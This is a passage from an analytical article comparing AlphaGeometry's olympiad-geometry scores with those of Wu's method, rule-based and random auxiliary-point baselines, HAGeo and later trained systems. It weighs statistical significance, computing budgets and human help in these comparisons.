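The public files also let others check for translation errors that make a problem easier. Sinha and colleagues checked the equations for only some of their translations. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the prover proved 17 of the 43 machine-made translations that human experts had rejected as unfaithful, so a successful proof is weak evidence that the translation is right. Hand translations are probably more accurate, but the score of 15 would be more reliable if someone else had checked every file.

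### What each program solved

The published totals are enough to work out how the programs' successes overlap. AlphaGeometry always runs DD+AR first, so it solves everything that DD+AR solves. The table's rows group the 30 problems by AlphaGeometry's result, and the columns group them by the result of Wu's method.

| | Wu's method solved | Wu's method failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by DD+AR alone | 8 | 6 | 14 |
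| Solved by AlphaGeometry only with its language model | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Not solved by AlphaGeometry | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Wu's method solved 57% of the problems in the first row, 45% in the second and 40% in the third. Each row has few problems, but the success of Wu's method seems to depend only weakly on how hard a problem is for AlphaGeometry. This makes sense because AlphaGeometry usually fails when it doesn't find the auxiliary points it needs, while Wu's method fails when the polynomials get too large.

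The table also gives a new estimate of the language model's contribution. Adding the model to DD+AR solved 11 more problems, but Wu's method can solve five of those without it. The model therefore accounts for only six problems that neither DD+AR nor Wu's method solves.

AlphaGeometry's score of 25 is four higher than the pair's 21. They both solved 19 problems, AlphaGeometry alone solved six, the pair alone solved two, and neither solved the other three. A sign test can show whether a difference like this might be due to the choice of problems. It ignores the problems on which the two programs agree and treats each of the other eight as a coin toss, which would be appropriate if the programs were equally strong. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction, is

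2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 2⁸ = 74/256 ≈ 0.29.

The numbers 1, 8 and 28 count the ways in which the weaker side could win none, one or two of the eight problems. Two equally strong programs would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Even a split of seven to one would give a probability of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so only a split of eight to nil would have been convincing.

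AlphaGeometry is still more likely to be the stronger program, but 30 problems are too few to be confident. If the same pattern continued on a set of 75 problems, the split would be 15 to 5 and the probability about 0.04.

By contrast, the test set is large enough to show a difference between AlphaGeometry and Wu's method alone. AlphaGeometry solved 12 problems that Wu's method did not, and Wu's method solved two that AlphaGeometry did not. If each program were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 14 problems, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.013. Correcting the baseline from 10 to 15 problems therefore narrows AlphaGeometry's lead over the best earlier program but doesn't remove it.

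Duan and colleagues found a faulty proof in AlphaGeometry's solution to problem 1 of 2020, which makes the comparison with the pair even less certain. Without that problem, AlphaGeometry's total is 24. The split becomes five to two, with a probability of 0.45, if the pair also failed on the problem, and six to three, with a probability of 0.51, if the pair solved it.

### Is the pair a fair baseline?

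Running two programs side by side and counting whatever either solves is a practical way to solve problems. If the aim is to find out what was possible without a language model, it makes no difference whether the proofs come from one program or two. One could still object that the pair is not really a method, since almost any two programs will solve more together than either does alone, and someone who tries many combinations can pick the best one afterwards. That is less of a concern here because combining the best algebraic prover with the engine AlphaGeometry already used was an obvious choice.

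Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raises its score from 25 to 27. The classical provers' score of 21 already includes Wu's method, so comparing 21 with 27 better measures what the language model adds. That whole gap comes from auxiliary points the model proposed. Comparing 21 with 25 is still relevant to whether someone needed AlphaGeometry to reach a given score.

A more serious objection is that nobody could have run this pair in 2023. Sinha and colleagues describe DD+AR as classic, but AR dates from the AlphaGeometry paper. Wu's method and the old DD were both available then, but Sinha and colleagues do not report a total for that combination. It would solve at least 15 problems, and no more than 21 if DD+AR solves everything that DD does. The best established score for software that existed before AlphaGeometry is therefore 15, and the score of 21 is for AlphaGeometry's own engine,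 without a neural network, combined with Wu's method.

Some researchers also object to algebraic provers in general. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), the paper on TongGeometry, says few people use Wu's method because its proofs are of limited interest to human readers and it needs too much time and memory. The complaint about time and memory is only partly true of olympiad problems, since Wu's method ran out of memory on 11 of them but took little time on the 15 it solved. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers should not dismiss the method only because its proofs are hard to read.

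The comparison with gold medallists is the weakest part of the paper. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27 problems, about one more than the gold medallists' average of 25.9. Sinha and colleagues called this the first AI method to outperform a gold medallist. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that the claim rests on a subset of IMO problems. If the faulty 2020 proof does not count and Wu's method cannot solve that problem, the combined total is 26, almost the same as the gold medallists' average.

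On all 50 problems from 2000 to 2024, the combination would almost certainly score below the average gold medallist, who solves 40.9. Chervonyi and colleagues leave its score on this set blank, but AlphaGeometry alone solves 27, and Wu's method adds two more, for a total of at least 29. To reach the gold medallist average, the combination would need 12 of the remaining 21. Wu's method has already failed in JGEX on three of those, which come from the original set, and it cannot handle another six because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points. The combination would therefore have to solve all 12 that are left.

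### Later tests

In December 2024, Sinha and colleagues presented their results at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Their paper, *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reports the same scores and adds a section on limitations. The researchers describe the results as work in progress and suggest that better software might let purely traditional methods outperform AlphaGeometry.

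No one appears to have published an independent re-run of Wu's method on IMO-AG-30 since then. Chervonyi and colleagues include the scores of 21 and 27 in their results table, but take them from Sinha and colleagues. It also seems that no one has published results from adding the missing constructions to JGEX and trying the four untranslated problems, although this would be a fairly direct way to find out whether 15 is still too low.

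A newer quantum computer experiment by Wang and colleagues included a 1978 olympiad problem, but they proved it with the full-angle method rather than Wu's algebraic method. Even for their simple theorem about a square, the first of the four divisions in Wu's method took 21 qubits, the quantum computer's basic units of memory.

The strongest recent results on IMO problems come from MechGeo, a system by Shen and colleagues. It attempted 43 IMO geometry problems that a language model had translated into Lean. MechGeo proved 29 as stated, 28 within two hours and one in slightly more. It found counterexamples to the other 14, usually because the translation lacked a condition. After experts repaired those statements, it proved all 14. It also proved problem 2 of the 2026 olympiad without any repair to the statement.

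The score of 43 reflects both the algebra and the ability of the language model that planned the proofs, so this was not a test of Wu's method. But the results follow the same pattern as Novotný's in 2004, when at least a third of the problems became provable only after a person had corrected their statements.

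## Choosing auxiliary points: a language model, fixed rules, chance and geometric heuristics

Wu's method uses only the points in the problem statement, but a rule-based engine often cannot finish a proof without extra points. AlphaGeometry uses its neural network only to add these points. Researchers can measure the network's contribution by replacing it with another source of points and counting how many problems the engine still solves. They have tried fixed rules, general-purpose language models, random choice and a search for coincidences in the drawing.

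### Why a proof may need a new point

The altitude problem starts with only the points A, B, C and H. Lines BH and CH are altitudes of triangle ABC, and the goal is to prove that AH is one too. In general, no three of these points form a right-angled triangle, so the engine can deduce little. Adding E, the point where line BH meets AC, creates several right-angled triangles.

Triangles AEB and HEC both have a right angle at E. Angles ABE and HCE are also equal, since each is 90° minus the angle at A. The triangles are therefore similar, which gives

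EA/EH = EB/EC, or equivalently EA/EB = EH/EC.

By the second equation, triangles AEH and BEC are also similar. A quarter turn about E takes the direction of EA to the direction of EB, and EH to EC. It therefore also takes the direction of AH to the direction of BC, so AH and BC are perpendicular.

The engine can exhaust the facts about a fixed set of points, but there is no limit to the points that could be added. Even if a prover considers only the places where existing lines cross, the lines through ten points in general position have up to 630 new crossings. If a proof needs three such points, there can be nearly 250 million ways to choose them in order.

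A neural network can be useful for choosing auxiliary points even if most of its suggestions are bad. A useless point wastes time, but the engine still derives every step, so the point cannot lead to a false proof as long as the engine's rules are sound.

### Learning from random figures

Few olympiad geometry proofs are machine-readable, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. Their program draws a figure by choosing constructions at random, and the engine derives every fact it can. For each fact, traceback finds the smallest set of points and hypotheses needed to prove it.

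Some of those points may be needed to prove the fact but not to state it. Suppose the random figure contains a triangle ABC, the feet D and E of two of its altitudes, and the point H where the altitudes meet. The engine derives that AH is perpendicular to BC. Stating this takes only A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses D and E. The program therefore moves the construction of D and E from the problem statement to the proof, which makes them auxiliary points. This produces a worked example of when to add auxiliary points.

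The program sampled nearly a billion sets of starting conditions. After 72 hours on 100,000 processors, it had produced about 500 million theorems with proofs, or 100 million after removing duplicates. Only 9 million of these proofs use an auxiliary point. Most of the 100 million theorems are also much easier than olympiad problems, and only about 50,000 (0.05%) have proofs longer than AlphaGeometry's average on the test set. The longest proof has 247 steps.

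The network is a transformer language model with 151 million parameters. It learned to continue texts made up of a problem's hypotheses, conclusion and proof. It was trained first on all 100 million examples, then on only the 9 million with auxiliary points. When AlphaGeometry solves a problem, it takes only constructions from the network and leaves the deductions to the engine.

Training on pure deduction nevertheless helped. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems with both training stages, 23 without the second stage, and 21 without the first, which covered pure deduction. Trinh and colleagues explain that the right point to add depends on what the engine can do with it. For example, *Newclid* reports that AlphaGeometry's engine could not find a proof for problem 1 of 2008 even when a person supplied four auxiliary points, while Newclid's engine found one with the same points.

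### How much data and search the network needs

AlphaGeometry chooses among the network's suggestions by beam search, which follows many promising paths at once. The network generates 32 constructions for the original figure, and the engine tries each one. If none leads to a proof, the network generates 32 more for each enlarged figure. From then on, the program keeps at most the 512 figures to which the network assigns the highest probability. The search can run for 16 rounds, which allows more than 200,000 engine runs per problem.

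Trinh and colleagues tested three reductions separately: training on a fifth of the data, keeping 8 figures instead of 512, and stopping after two rounds instead of 16. In each case AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems. Since the engine alone solves 14, the network added seven problems in each reduced version, compared with eleven in the full version.

The two-round result means that at least seven of the eleven problems need no more than two auxiliary points. Two rounds allow only 32 + 32² = 1,056 engine runs, less than 1% of the full search. The remaining four problems took a much larger search, more training data, or both. A well-trained network may be necessary for those, but a cruder method that can try a few thousand points might also solve the easier seven.

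### Fixed rules and general language models

The best alternative in the AlphaGeometry paper was the list of fixed rules from Chou and colleagues, which solved 18 problems. One rule applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. It extends AO past O to a point C with OC = OA, so that A, B and C lie on a circle centered at O, which the engine can then use. But a rule like this can add a point only when the figure contains its pattern. Once the program has tried every point the rules provide, more computing time cannot help.

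General language models did worse. GPT-4, given detailed instructions and worked examples, raised the engine's score by only one problem, to 15. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same role. Each solved 17 problems with AlphaGeometry's engine and 17 with the paper's own engine, Euclidea, which solves 16 alone. Most of the problems these models helped with needed at most one auxiliary point. Stronger general models have since appeared, so these scores are a poor guide to what they could do now.

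In January 2024, the best evidence for learning was the difference between the 18 problems solved with a list of rules and the 25 solved with AlphaGeometry's network. This is good evidence that the network chooses better points than that one list, but it doesn't show much about other methods without a network. For almost two years, hardly anyone tested a better method of that kind on these problems.

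### Looking for coincidences in the drawing

HAGeo, which Duan and colleagues presented in December 2025, chooses points without a neural network and runs entirely on CPUs. It relies on familiar advice for olympiad contestants that a point lying on more lines or circles than expected is probably important.

The program calculates coordinates for the figure and looks for such points among six kinds of candidate. In the examples below, H is the point where the altitudes of triangle ABC meet, and the circumcircle is the circle through A, B and C.

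| Kind of candidate | Example |
|---|---|
| Point where at least three lines meet | The three lines from the triangle's corners to the points where the inscribed circle touches the opposite sides |
| Point where at least three lines and circles meet, including at least one circle | The bisector of angle A, the perpendicular bisector of BC, and the circumcircle |
| Midpoint that also lies on another line or circle | The midpoint of AH, on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides |
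| Reflection of one point in another that lies on a line or circle | The reflection of H in the midpoint of BC, on the circumcircle |
| Foot of a perpendicular that also lies on another line | The foot of the perpendicular from B to the bisector of angle A, on the line through the midpoints of AB and BC |
| Random construction | The third corner of an equilateral triangle on two existing points |

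For the first five kinds, the coincidence must be non-trivial. For example, the midpoint of AB always lies on line AB, so that alone does not make it a candidate.

In the earlier drawing of the altitude problem, A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0), C = (4, 0) and H = (1, 1), so the midpoint of AH is (1, 2). The circle through the midpoints of the sides has centre (1.5, 1) and squared radius 1.25. The squared distance from (1, 2) to the centre is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, so the midpoint of AH lies on the circle. If that circle is already in the figure, the midpoint of AH is a candidate auxiliary point.

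The coordinates only suggest points, and the engine still has to prove any relation it uses. Some coincidences hold only in the particular drawing. Here, the reflection of B in H is (2, 2), which lies on AC, but in most triangles it would not. Trying such a point usually just wastes an attempt.

The random constructions are useful because a proof can need a point with no obvious special property. The point E, which completes the proof above, lies on only two lines of the altitude figure in most triangles. None of the first five kinds would include it, but a random construction could.

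Each attempt has up to six rounds. In each round HAGeo lists the candidates, picks one at random and adds it to the figure, which may create new coincidences for the next round. It then runs the engine on the enlarged figure. If the engine fails, HAGeo discards the added points and starts again, up to 4,096 times on the olympiad problems. A special rule gives an existing point a second name when it lies on several lines and circles, so that the engine can use the technique of proving that two points coincide.

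Duan and colleagues cite a fixed rule that adds the midpoint of AD when M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of CD. The lines from that point to M and N are parallel to BD and AC, respectively, which may or may not be useful. HAGeo would consider every midpoint, but it would list this one only if it also lay on some other line or circle.

### Random points solve 25 of the thirty

Duan and colleagues also tested a version that uses only random constructions, which shows how well the engine performs without guidance in choosing auxiliary points.

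| Source of auxiliary points | Engine | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | HAGeo's | 15 |
| Random constructions | HAGeo's | 25 |
| HAGeo's heuristics | HAGeo's | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry's network | AlphaGeometry's | 24 |

The last score excludes AlphaGeometry's faulty proof of a 2020 problem. An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand. HAGeo also solved the 2024 and 2025 geometry problems, which are not in the set, in under 20 seconds each.

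Adding points at random therefore matches AlphaGeometry's published score. This can work despite the huge number of possible points because a problem can have many proofs, and the program needs to find only one. It also gets thousands of attempts, with several points in each. Results from the two-round version of AlphaGeometry had already shown that many of these problems need only one or two auxiliary points.

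HAGeo can also solve harder problems, such as Problem 6 of 2008, which AlphaGeometry failed to solve. The problem is to prove that two common tangents of two circles meet on a third circle. HAGeo's proof adds only two points, both feet of perpendiculars.

*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, describes HAGeo as a purely heuristic strategy that reaches gold-medal level, as AlphaGeometry2 does. This is true of the average on these thirty problems, but they are an easier sample of olympiad geometry. Nobody seems to have published HAGeo's score on all 50 problems from 2000 to 2024.

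Thirty problems are also too few to rank the programs with confidence. Even if HAGeo solved every problem that AlphaGeometry did and four more, a sign test would give a probability of 0.125 for a split this uneven between equally strong programs. For HAGeo's lead of three over random points, the probability would be at least 0.25.

### The 409 rated problems

Duan and colleagues built a larger set, HAGeo-409, to get a better test. They collected more than 2,000 problems from the contest archive of the website Art of Problem Solving and translated over 1,000 of them. They kept those that ShuZhiMi users had rated for difficulty and added about 50 problems from ShuZhiMi. The table gives the number solved at each difficulty, and its column headings give the number of attempts per problem.

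| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 | HAGeo, 2,048 | Random, 8,192 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

Choosing points well matters much more here than on the thirty olympiad problems. With the same engine, the same translations and 2,048 attempts each, HAGeo's geometric heuristics solve 59 more problems than random points do. Giving the random version four times as many attempts adds only 14 problems, so it still solves 45 fewer than the heuristics do with 2,048.

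No method in the table solves many of the hardest problems. Of the 65 rated 5 or higher, HAGeo solves nine with 8,192 attempts. Some of the unsolved problems may need a long sequence of specific points, which random selection rarely produces, and others may need geometry that the engine lacks.

AlphaGeometry's results are harder to interpret. It solves 27 fewer problems than random points, but the two have identical scores on problems rated 4 or higher. The conditions under which AlphaGeometry ran could account for the gap, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the trained network is worse than chance.

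### Why the comparison does not isolate the network

HAGeo changed AlphaGeometry's engine and geometry language as well as replacing its neural network. The new engine is about 24 times as fast and lets two names refer to the same point. The new language treats lines and circles as objects, whereas AlphaGeometry's describes everything through points. Either change might help HAGeo even if both programs added the same auxiliary points.

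AlphaGeometry also had a much smaller search than in its original test. To finish within an hour and a half on a 64-core machine, Duan and colleagues kept 16 figures per round instead of 512 and stopped after eight rounds instead of 16, although they doubled the suggestions per figure to 64. This allows roughly 7,200 engine runs per problem, about a thirtieth of the original maximum. They considered 2,048 HAGeo attempts roughly comparable to this reduced search. In the original paper, AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems instead of 25 when it kept only 8 figures per round.

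This reduction was necessary because AlphaGeometry's engine is slow. At the engines' average speeds without auxiliary points, 64 cores can complete about 8,100 runs of AlphaGeometry's engine in an hour and a half, but nearly 200,000 of HAGeo's. These are rough estimates because auxiliary points slow both engines, but they show that only HAGeo could make use of most of the available time.

The time limit on each engine run probably also affected AlphaGeometry more than HAGeo. Duan and colleagues limited every run to 60 seconds, which is far above the average run time of HAGeo's engine but not much above that of AlphaGeometry's. The limit may therefore have interrupted proofs that AlphaGeometry's engine would have completed.

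The choice of problems may also favour HAGeo. The researchers first translated the problems into HAGeo's language, dropped those it could not express, and then translated the rest for AlphaGeometry. They did try to make the two versions match. For example, when the AlphaGeometry version had to introduce the centre of a circle, they added that point to the HAGeo version too.

The conditions were different for the thirty olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry's score comes from its original run, which used four graphics processors per problem and a shared pool of 10,000 ordinary processors. HAGeo and the random version used a single 64-core machine. The hardware favoured AlphaGeometry, which makes the random version's score of 25 more impressive, but the systems still differed in their engines.

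A clean test would change only the source of the auxiliary points. One version could give AlphaGeometry's original engine random constructions instead of the network's, with the same problem translations, number of engine runs and time limit per run, and a similar number of added points. The random version would be worth repeating several times, because its score depends partly on luck. The reverse test would use a network to choose points for HAGeo's engine. For a fair comparison, that network would first need training on proofs from HAGeo's engine, since the best points for one engine may not suit another.

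No published test seems to meet these conditions, but the random result still weakens the original argument for learning. AlphaGeometry's score of 25 looked impressive partly because fixed rules reached only 18, and random points also reached 25 once the engine was better. It is still unknown how many problems random points would solve with AlphaGeometry's engine.

### The case for learning

The best evidence that learning helps comes from later systems. AlphaGeometry2's engine alone solves 15 of the 30 problems, the same as HAGeo's, and it is also fast and allows two names for one point. With its trained models, AlphaGeometry2 solves all 30. Chervonyi and colleagues report that it solves 28 in a configuration based on the original AlphaGeometry's. With engines of similar strength, programs therefore solve 25 problems using random points, 28 using HAGeo's heuristics, and 28 to 30 using trained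 networks. The programs use different amounts of computing, and none can score above 30, so the set cannot show how large the networks' advantage might be.

On the full set of 50 problems, AlphaGeometry2's engine solves 16 alone, and its language models add another 26, for a total of 42. Its developers trained several models, some already specialised in mathematics, on about 300 million generated theorems. Half of these theorems needed auxiliary points, compared with 9% in AlphaGeometry's training data.

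AlphaGeometry2's models also receive more information about each problem than AlphaGeometry's network, whose input was only the problem statement and the points added so far. Their input also includes three lists of facts: those the engine has derived, further facts that would follow if the conclusion were true, and others that hold in the numerical drawing. The second list lets the models work backwards from the goal, whereas HAGeo chooses its points without using the conclusion. The third includes the kind of coincidence that HAGeo looks for.

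Even so, AlphaGeometry2 depends heavily on search. Chervonyi and colleagues tested their models without a search tree on 26 problems that need auxiliary points. Taking only the most probable answer solved two of them, and sampling 32 answers solved nine. In the full system, several searches with different settings run in parallel and share the facts they prove. One search might explore many points to a small depth, while another follows fewer paths further. The models therefore help mostly by making good points likely enough for a large search to find them.

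Part of the skill of choosing auxiliary points is easy to learn. After only 250 training steps, one model solved 27 of the 50 problems with the new engine, as many as the complete original AlphaGeometry. The engine alone solved 16. Without a random or heuristic baseline on the same 50 problems, it is hard to tell how many of the other 11 needed a trained model.

TongGeometry uses one language model to suggest points and a second to estimate how many steps remain. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* reports that the system solves all thirty problems in at most 38 minutes each, on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card. Without the second model it solves 28, missing problem 6 of 2000 and problem 6 of 2008. Both are among the hardest in the set, though HAGeo also solved the 2008 problem.

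TongGeometry's developers also built a set of 225 olympiad problems. TongGeometry's engine alone solves 101 of them, and the language models raise the score to 183. The original AlphaGeometry solves 102, and its engine alone solves 74. TongGeometry's models add 82 problems and AlphaGeometry's network adds 28, which suggests that TongGeometry's models contribute far more. However, the developers took the problems from the same pool of olympiad examples that guided the generation of TongGeometry's training data. None of the problems appear in that data, but the data probably suits this test better than it would an unrelated one.

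TongGeometry learned from more than random figures, because its developers used statistics from 196 olympiad problems to guide a 30-day search that produced 6.7 billion problems needing auxiliary points. The system still tends to fail when a proof needs a long series of connected constructions. The developers suggest that this is because examples become exponentially rarer as the number of constructions grows.

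### Newer trained systems

More recent systems differ in what their networks learn. Seed-Geometry, the geometry part of a ByteDance system described in *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), solved 43 of the 50 problems after training on 230 million problems. *Seed-Prover* reports that adding a second model to estimate the remaining steps could make results worse in a large search, because the estimates were often badly wrong. TongGeometry, which used a smaller search, had benefited from such a model. Seed-Geometry's network is also not given the conclusion to be proved. Like HAGeo, it uses only the figure to assess a point, so many useful points must be recognisable without knowing the goal.

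*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents InternGeometry, which solved 44 of the 50. It starts from a general language model with 32 billion parameters and needs only about 13,000 geometry examples. It makes up to 256 attempts of 200 steps at each problem. At each step, it reasons in ordinary language, then adds a point or proposes an intermediate claim for the engine to check. When it could only add points, its score fell to 35.

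InternGeometry's result is evidence that a general model can learn to choose points by experimenting with the figure. The small number of examples understates its training, because the underlying model had already learned a lot of mathematics. InternGeometry's engine also uses theorems that AlphaGeometry's lacks, and some of the 44 solutions may depend on them.

A system with a trained network can score lower than one that adds points at random. For Euclid-Omni, Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 generated problems. The full system solved 22 of the thirty olympiad problems, compared with 16 for its engine alone. AlphaGeometry solved 21 when trained on 20 million examples, and HAGeo's engine solved 25 with random points. The engines differ too much for these scores to compare the network directly with chance. Euclid-Omni also solved 223 of the 231 JGEX problems,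 but Li and colleagues did not test it on HAGeo-409.

One newer trained system does have a published score on the 409 problems. In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a million generated problems, each with a diagram as well as text. They wanted the model to detect visual patterns that suggest where to add a point, such as symmetry or several lines meeting at one point. HAGeo looks for some of the same patterns by calculation.

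GenesisGeo solved 278 of the 409 problems, 101 more than Duan and colleagues found for AlphaGeometry. HAGeo solved 263 with 2,048 attempts and 287 with 8,192. On the thirty olympiad problems, GenesisGeo solved 29 and HAGeo 28. GenesisGeo has its own engine, with added rules about circles and intersections, so these totals don't separate the model's contribution from the engine's. Tests of AlphaGeometry2, TongGeometry or Seed-Geometry on the 409 problems would be more informative, since those systems have the strongest results elsewhere, but none seems to have been published.

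## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

How AlphaGeometry compares with programs without a neural network depends on the baseline. It solves fifteen more problems than Wu's method as Trinh and colleagues ran it, ten more than the re-run of that method, seven more than the engine with fixed rules, and four more than the pair of classical provers. It ties with the random-points baseline and solves three fewer than HAGeo, which solves 28. These programs date from different years, ran on different machines and had different kinds of human help, and some produce proofs that hardly anyone could read. How much each difference matters depends on what the comparison is for.

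### What existed before January 2024

To find out what AlphaGeometry made newly possible, one has to compare it with programs that someone could have run in 2023.

| Part | Date | Available in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | 1978 | yes, in JGEX |
| Gröbner bases applied to geometry | 1986 | yes, in JGEX and, in a faster version, in GeoGebra |
| Deductive database (DD) | 2000 | yes, in JGEX |
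| Chou's rules for auxiliary points | by 2011 | yes |
| JGEX | described in 2011, source code opened in 2016 | yes |
| Gaussian elimination for angles and ratios | 2020 | yes, in GeoLogic |
| AR, and its combination with DD | January 2024 | no |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | January 2024 | no |
| TongGeometry's redesigned DD | December 2024 | no |
| HAGeo's heuristics | December 2025 | no |

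JGEX was available but obscure. Thaller and Kovács write in *Online Generation of Proofs Without Words* (2022) that the long wait for its source code prevented wider use. The original version had no installer, so users had to compile it themselves. Kovács and Vujic, who compare the program to "a relic found in the attic", counted 175 installations worldwide in May 2023. JGEX was still a capable prover, and Marić and colleagues had noted in 2012 that it contained the complete version of Wu's method, while their own prover had only a partial one.

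A careful tester in 2023 could therefore probably have solved 15 of the 30 problems with Wu's method. Adding the old DD would have brought the total to between 15 and 21.

The likeliest totals are in the middle of that range. DD+AR solves 14 problems, and Wu's method fails on six of those. If DD's seven problems were a random half of the 14, Wu's method would fail on three of them on average, giving a total of 18. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that it fails on two, three or four of them is

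[C(6, 2)·C(8, 5) + C(6, 3)·C(8, 4) + C(6, 4)·C(8, 3)] / C(14, 7) = 3,080/3,432 ≈ 0.90.

The total would be 17, 18 or 19 about 90% of the time. This estimate may be slightly too high, because the problems DD can solve without AR are probably easier, and Wu's method may solve more of them. But Chou's rules for auxiliary points raised DD's score from seven to nine, which could raise the total by up to two.

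A total of 17 or 18 is above the average contestant's 15.2, so software that could beat that average on these problems probably existed before AlphaGeometry, but nobody had run it on them. The 2023 baseline would have been about 18, the same score as the fixed-rule engine that AlphaGeometry's developers built themselves.

The deductive database method dates from 2000, and the old version solves seven problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* reports that TongGeometry's engine solves 18 using only a redesigned deductive database. Its developers have not released the details, so the redesigned database may include some steps that AlphaGeometry assigns to AR. But if the description is accurate, much of the difference between 7 and 18 comes from better rules and programming, which someone could have worked out at any time after 2000. The old score is therefore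 a poor measure of what the method could do, although it fairly measures what people could run in 2023.

### Machines

The programs also used very different amounts of computing.

| Run | Machines | Time | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method and DD+AR, April 2024 | one laptop with 16 GB of memory | 5 minutes per problem | 21 |
| Wu's method, January 2024 | not reported | 48 hours per problem | 10 |
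| DD+AR with fixed rules | 250 CPU workers | 1.5 hours per problem | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, solving problems | 4 GPUs per problem and 10,000 CPU workers shared by all thirty | see below | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry, making its training data | 100,000 CPU workers | 72 hours, once | – |
| HAGeo | 64 CPU cores | 1.5 hours | 28 |

Google DeepMind announced that AlphaGeometry solved its 25 problems within the contest's time limit, but this result was calculated rather than timed. Trinh and colleagues measured how long the engine and the language model took, then worked out how many processors AlphaGeometry would have needed to finish each problem in time. According to AlphaGeometry's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, it would have needed four V100 GPUs and 250 CPU workers.

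Giving the older provers the same hardware would change little. Extra processors do not help Wu's method, but more memory might, because it ran out of memory rather than time on the laptop. Bethgelab's *simplegeometry* page gives instructions for raising JGEX's memory limit to 10 GB, but says the published results used Bethgelab's default settings. The fixed-rule engine already had a budget chosen to match AlphaGeometry's.

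Running AlphaGeometry on the laptop would change the comparison more. On the machine that Duan and colleagues used, one run of its engine took about 43 seconds on average, so eight cores could complete roughly 56 runs in five minutes. That is enough to try the language model's first 32 suggestions and a few from the second round. AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems with two complete rounds, so it should solve no more than 21 on the laptop, where the classical pair solves 21. AlphaGeometry's lead of four therefore depends on a large computing budget, although perhaps only AlphaGeometry could make good use of one.

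The computing used for training is harder to compare. Generating AlphaGeometry's training data took 7.2 million worker-hours, or about 820 years on one processor. That would be enough for 19,200 searches by the fixed-rule engine at its limit of 375 worker-hours per problem. It comes to 240,000 worker-hours for each of the thirty test problems, but the data was generated only once, so the share per problem shrinks as the program is used on more problems. Leaving this computing out is reasonable when measuring how quickly a finished program can solve a new problem, but misleading when measuring how efficiently someone could have solved these thirty.

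### Human help

People helped all of these programs, either through work done once that applied to all the problems or through separate work on each problem. Help with individual problems is more likely to distort a comparison, because the helper can see where the program is failing.

Someone had to translate the problems into a form each program could read. Every problem in IMO-AG-30 fits AlphaGeometry's language because Trinh and colleagues left out those that did not. The set was not selected to fit JGEX, the program that ran Wu's method, and Sinha and colleagues could translate only 26 of the 30 problems for it. Wu's method solved 58% of the problems it received and AlphaGeometry solved 83%, so AlphaGeometry keeps a clear lead, but a test set selected to fit JGEX would have been more favorable to Wu's method.

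The JGEX translations also took some manual work. For both halves of problem 2 of 2002, the user has to open a second copy of the program and redraw the figure before the prover will work. Bethgelab provides 27 files, one more than the number of problems the paper counts as translatable, and doesn't explain the extra one.

Novotný's 2004 experiment involved more help, since Novotný had to add non-degeneracy conditions by hand for all 11 proofs. Many such conditions are harmless. For example, contestants may assume that the corners of a triangle are not on one line, so a program may too. But someone who watches a proof fail might keep adding conditions until it succeeds, and one of those conditions might assume too much. Wu's method produces its own conditions, so its 15 proofs are easier to accept as a program's results than Novotný's 11.

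Hand-written rules are help of the first kind, since the same rules apply to every problem. Chou and colleagues supplied 75 deduction rules and 18 rules for auxiliary points. AlphaGeometry also depends on hand-written rules. The phrase "without human demonstrations" in its paper's title means that the language model learned from no human proofs, but people wrote the deduction rules used by the engine that generated its training data.

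Another concern is that HAGeo's rules may have benefited from hindsight. Its developers wrote them after the thirty problems and AlphaGeometry's solutions were public, and could have favoured constructions that those problems need, even unintentionally. Chou and colleagues could not have done this, at least for problems set after they wrote their rules. The concern is minor because HAGeo also did well on other problems, solving 287 of the 409 in the larger set, and because its heuristics are general advice about where lines and circles meet.

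A person can suggest the auxiliary points instead of the language model. According to Newclid's documentation, with this help AlphaGeometry's engine can solve one of the five problems that AlphaGeometry missed, and Newclid's engine can solve two. These results help show whether the engine or the choice of points caused a failure, but they don't belong in a table of what programs can do alone.

### Whether the proof has to be readable

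Some researchers think that algebraic provers should not count at all. In the 2019 discussion that Commelin started, Patrick Massot asked whether brute force counts as AI, in combinatorics as well as geometry. A computer can sometimes settle an olympiad combinatorics problem by checking more cases than any person could. Miroslav Olšák objected that algebraic methods do not carry over to other fields, and Trinh and colleagues also prefer search because it is "more human-like and general-purpose".

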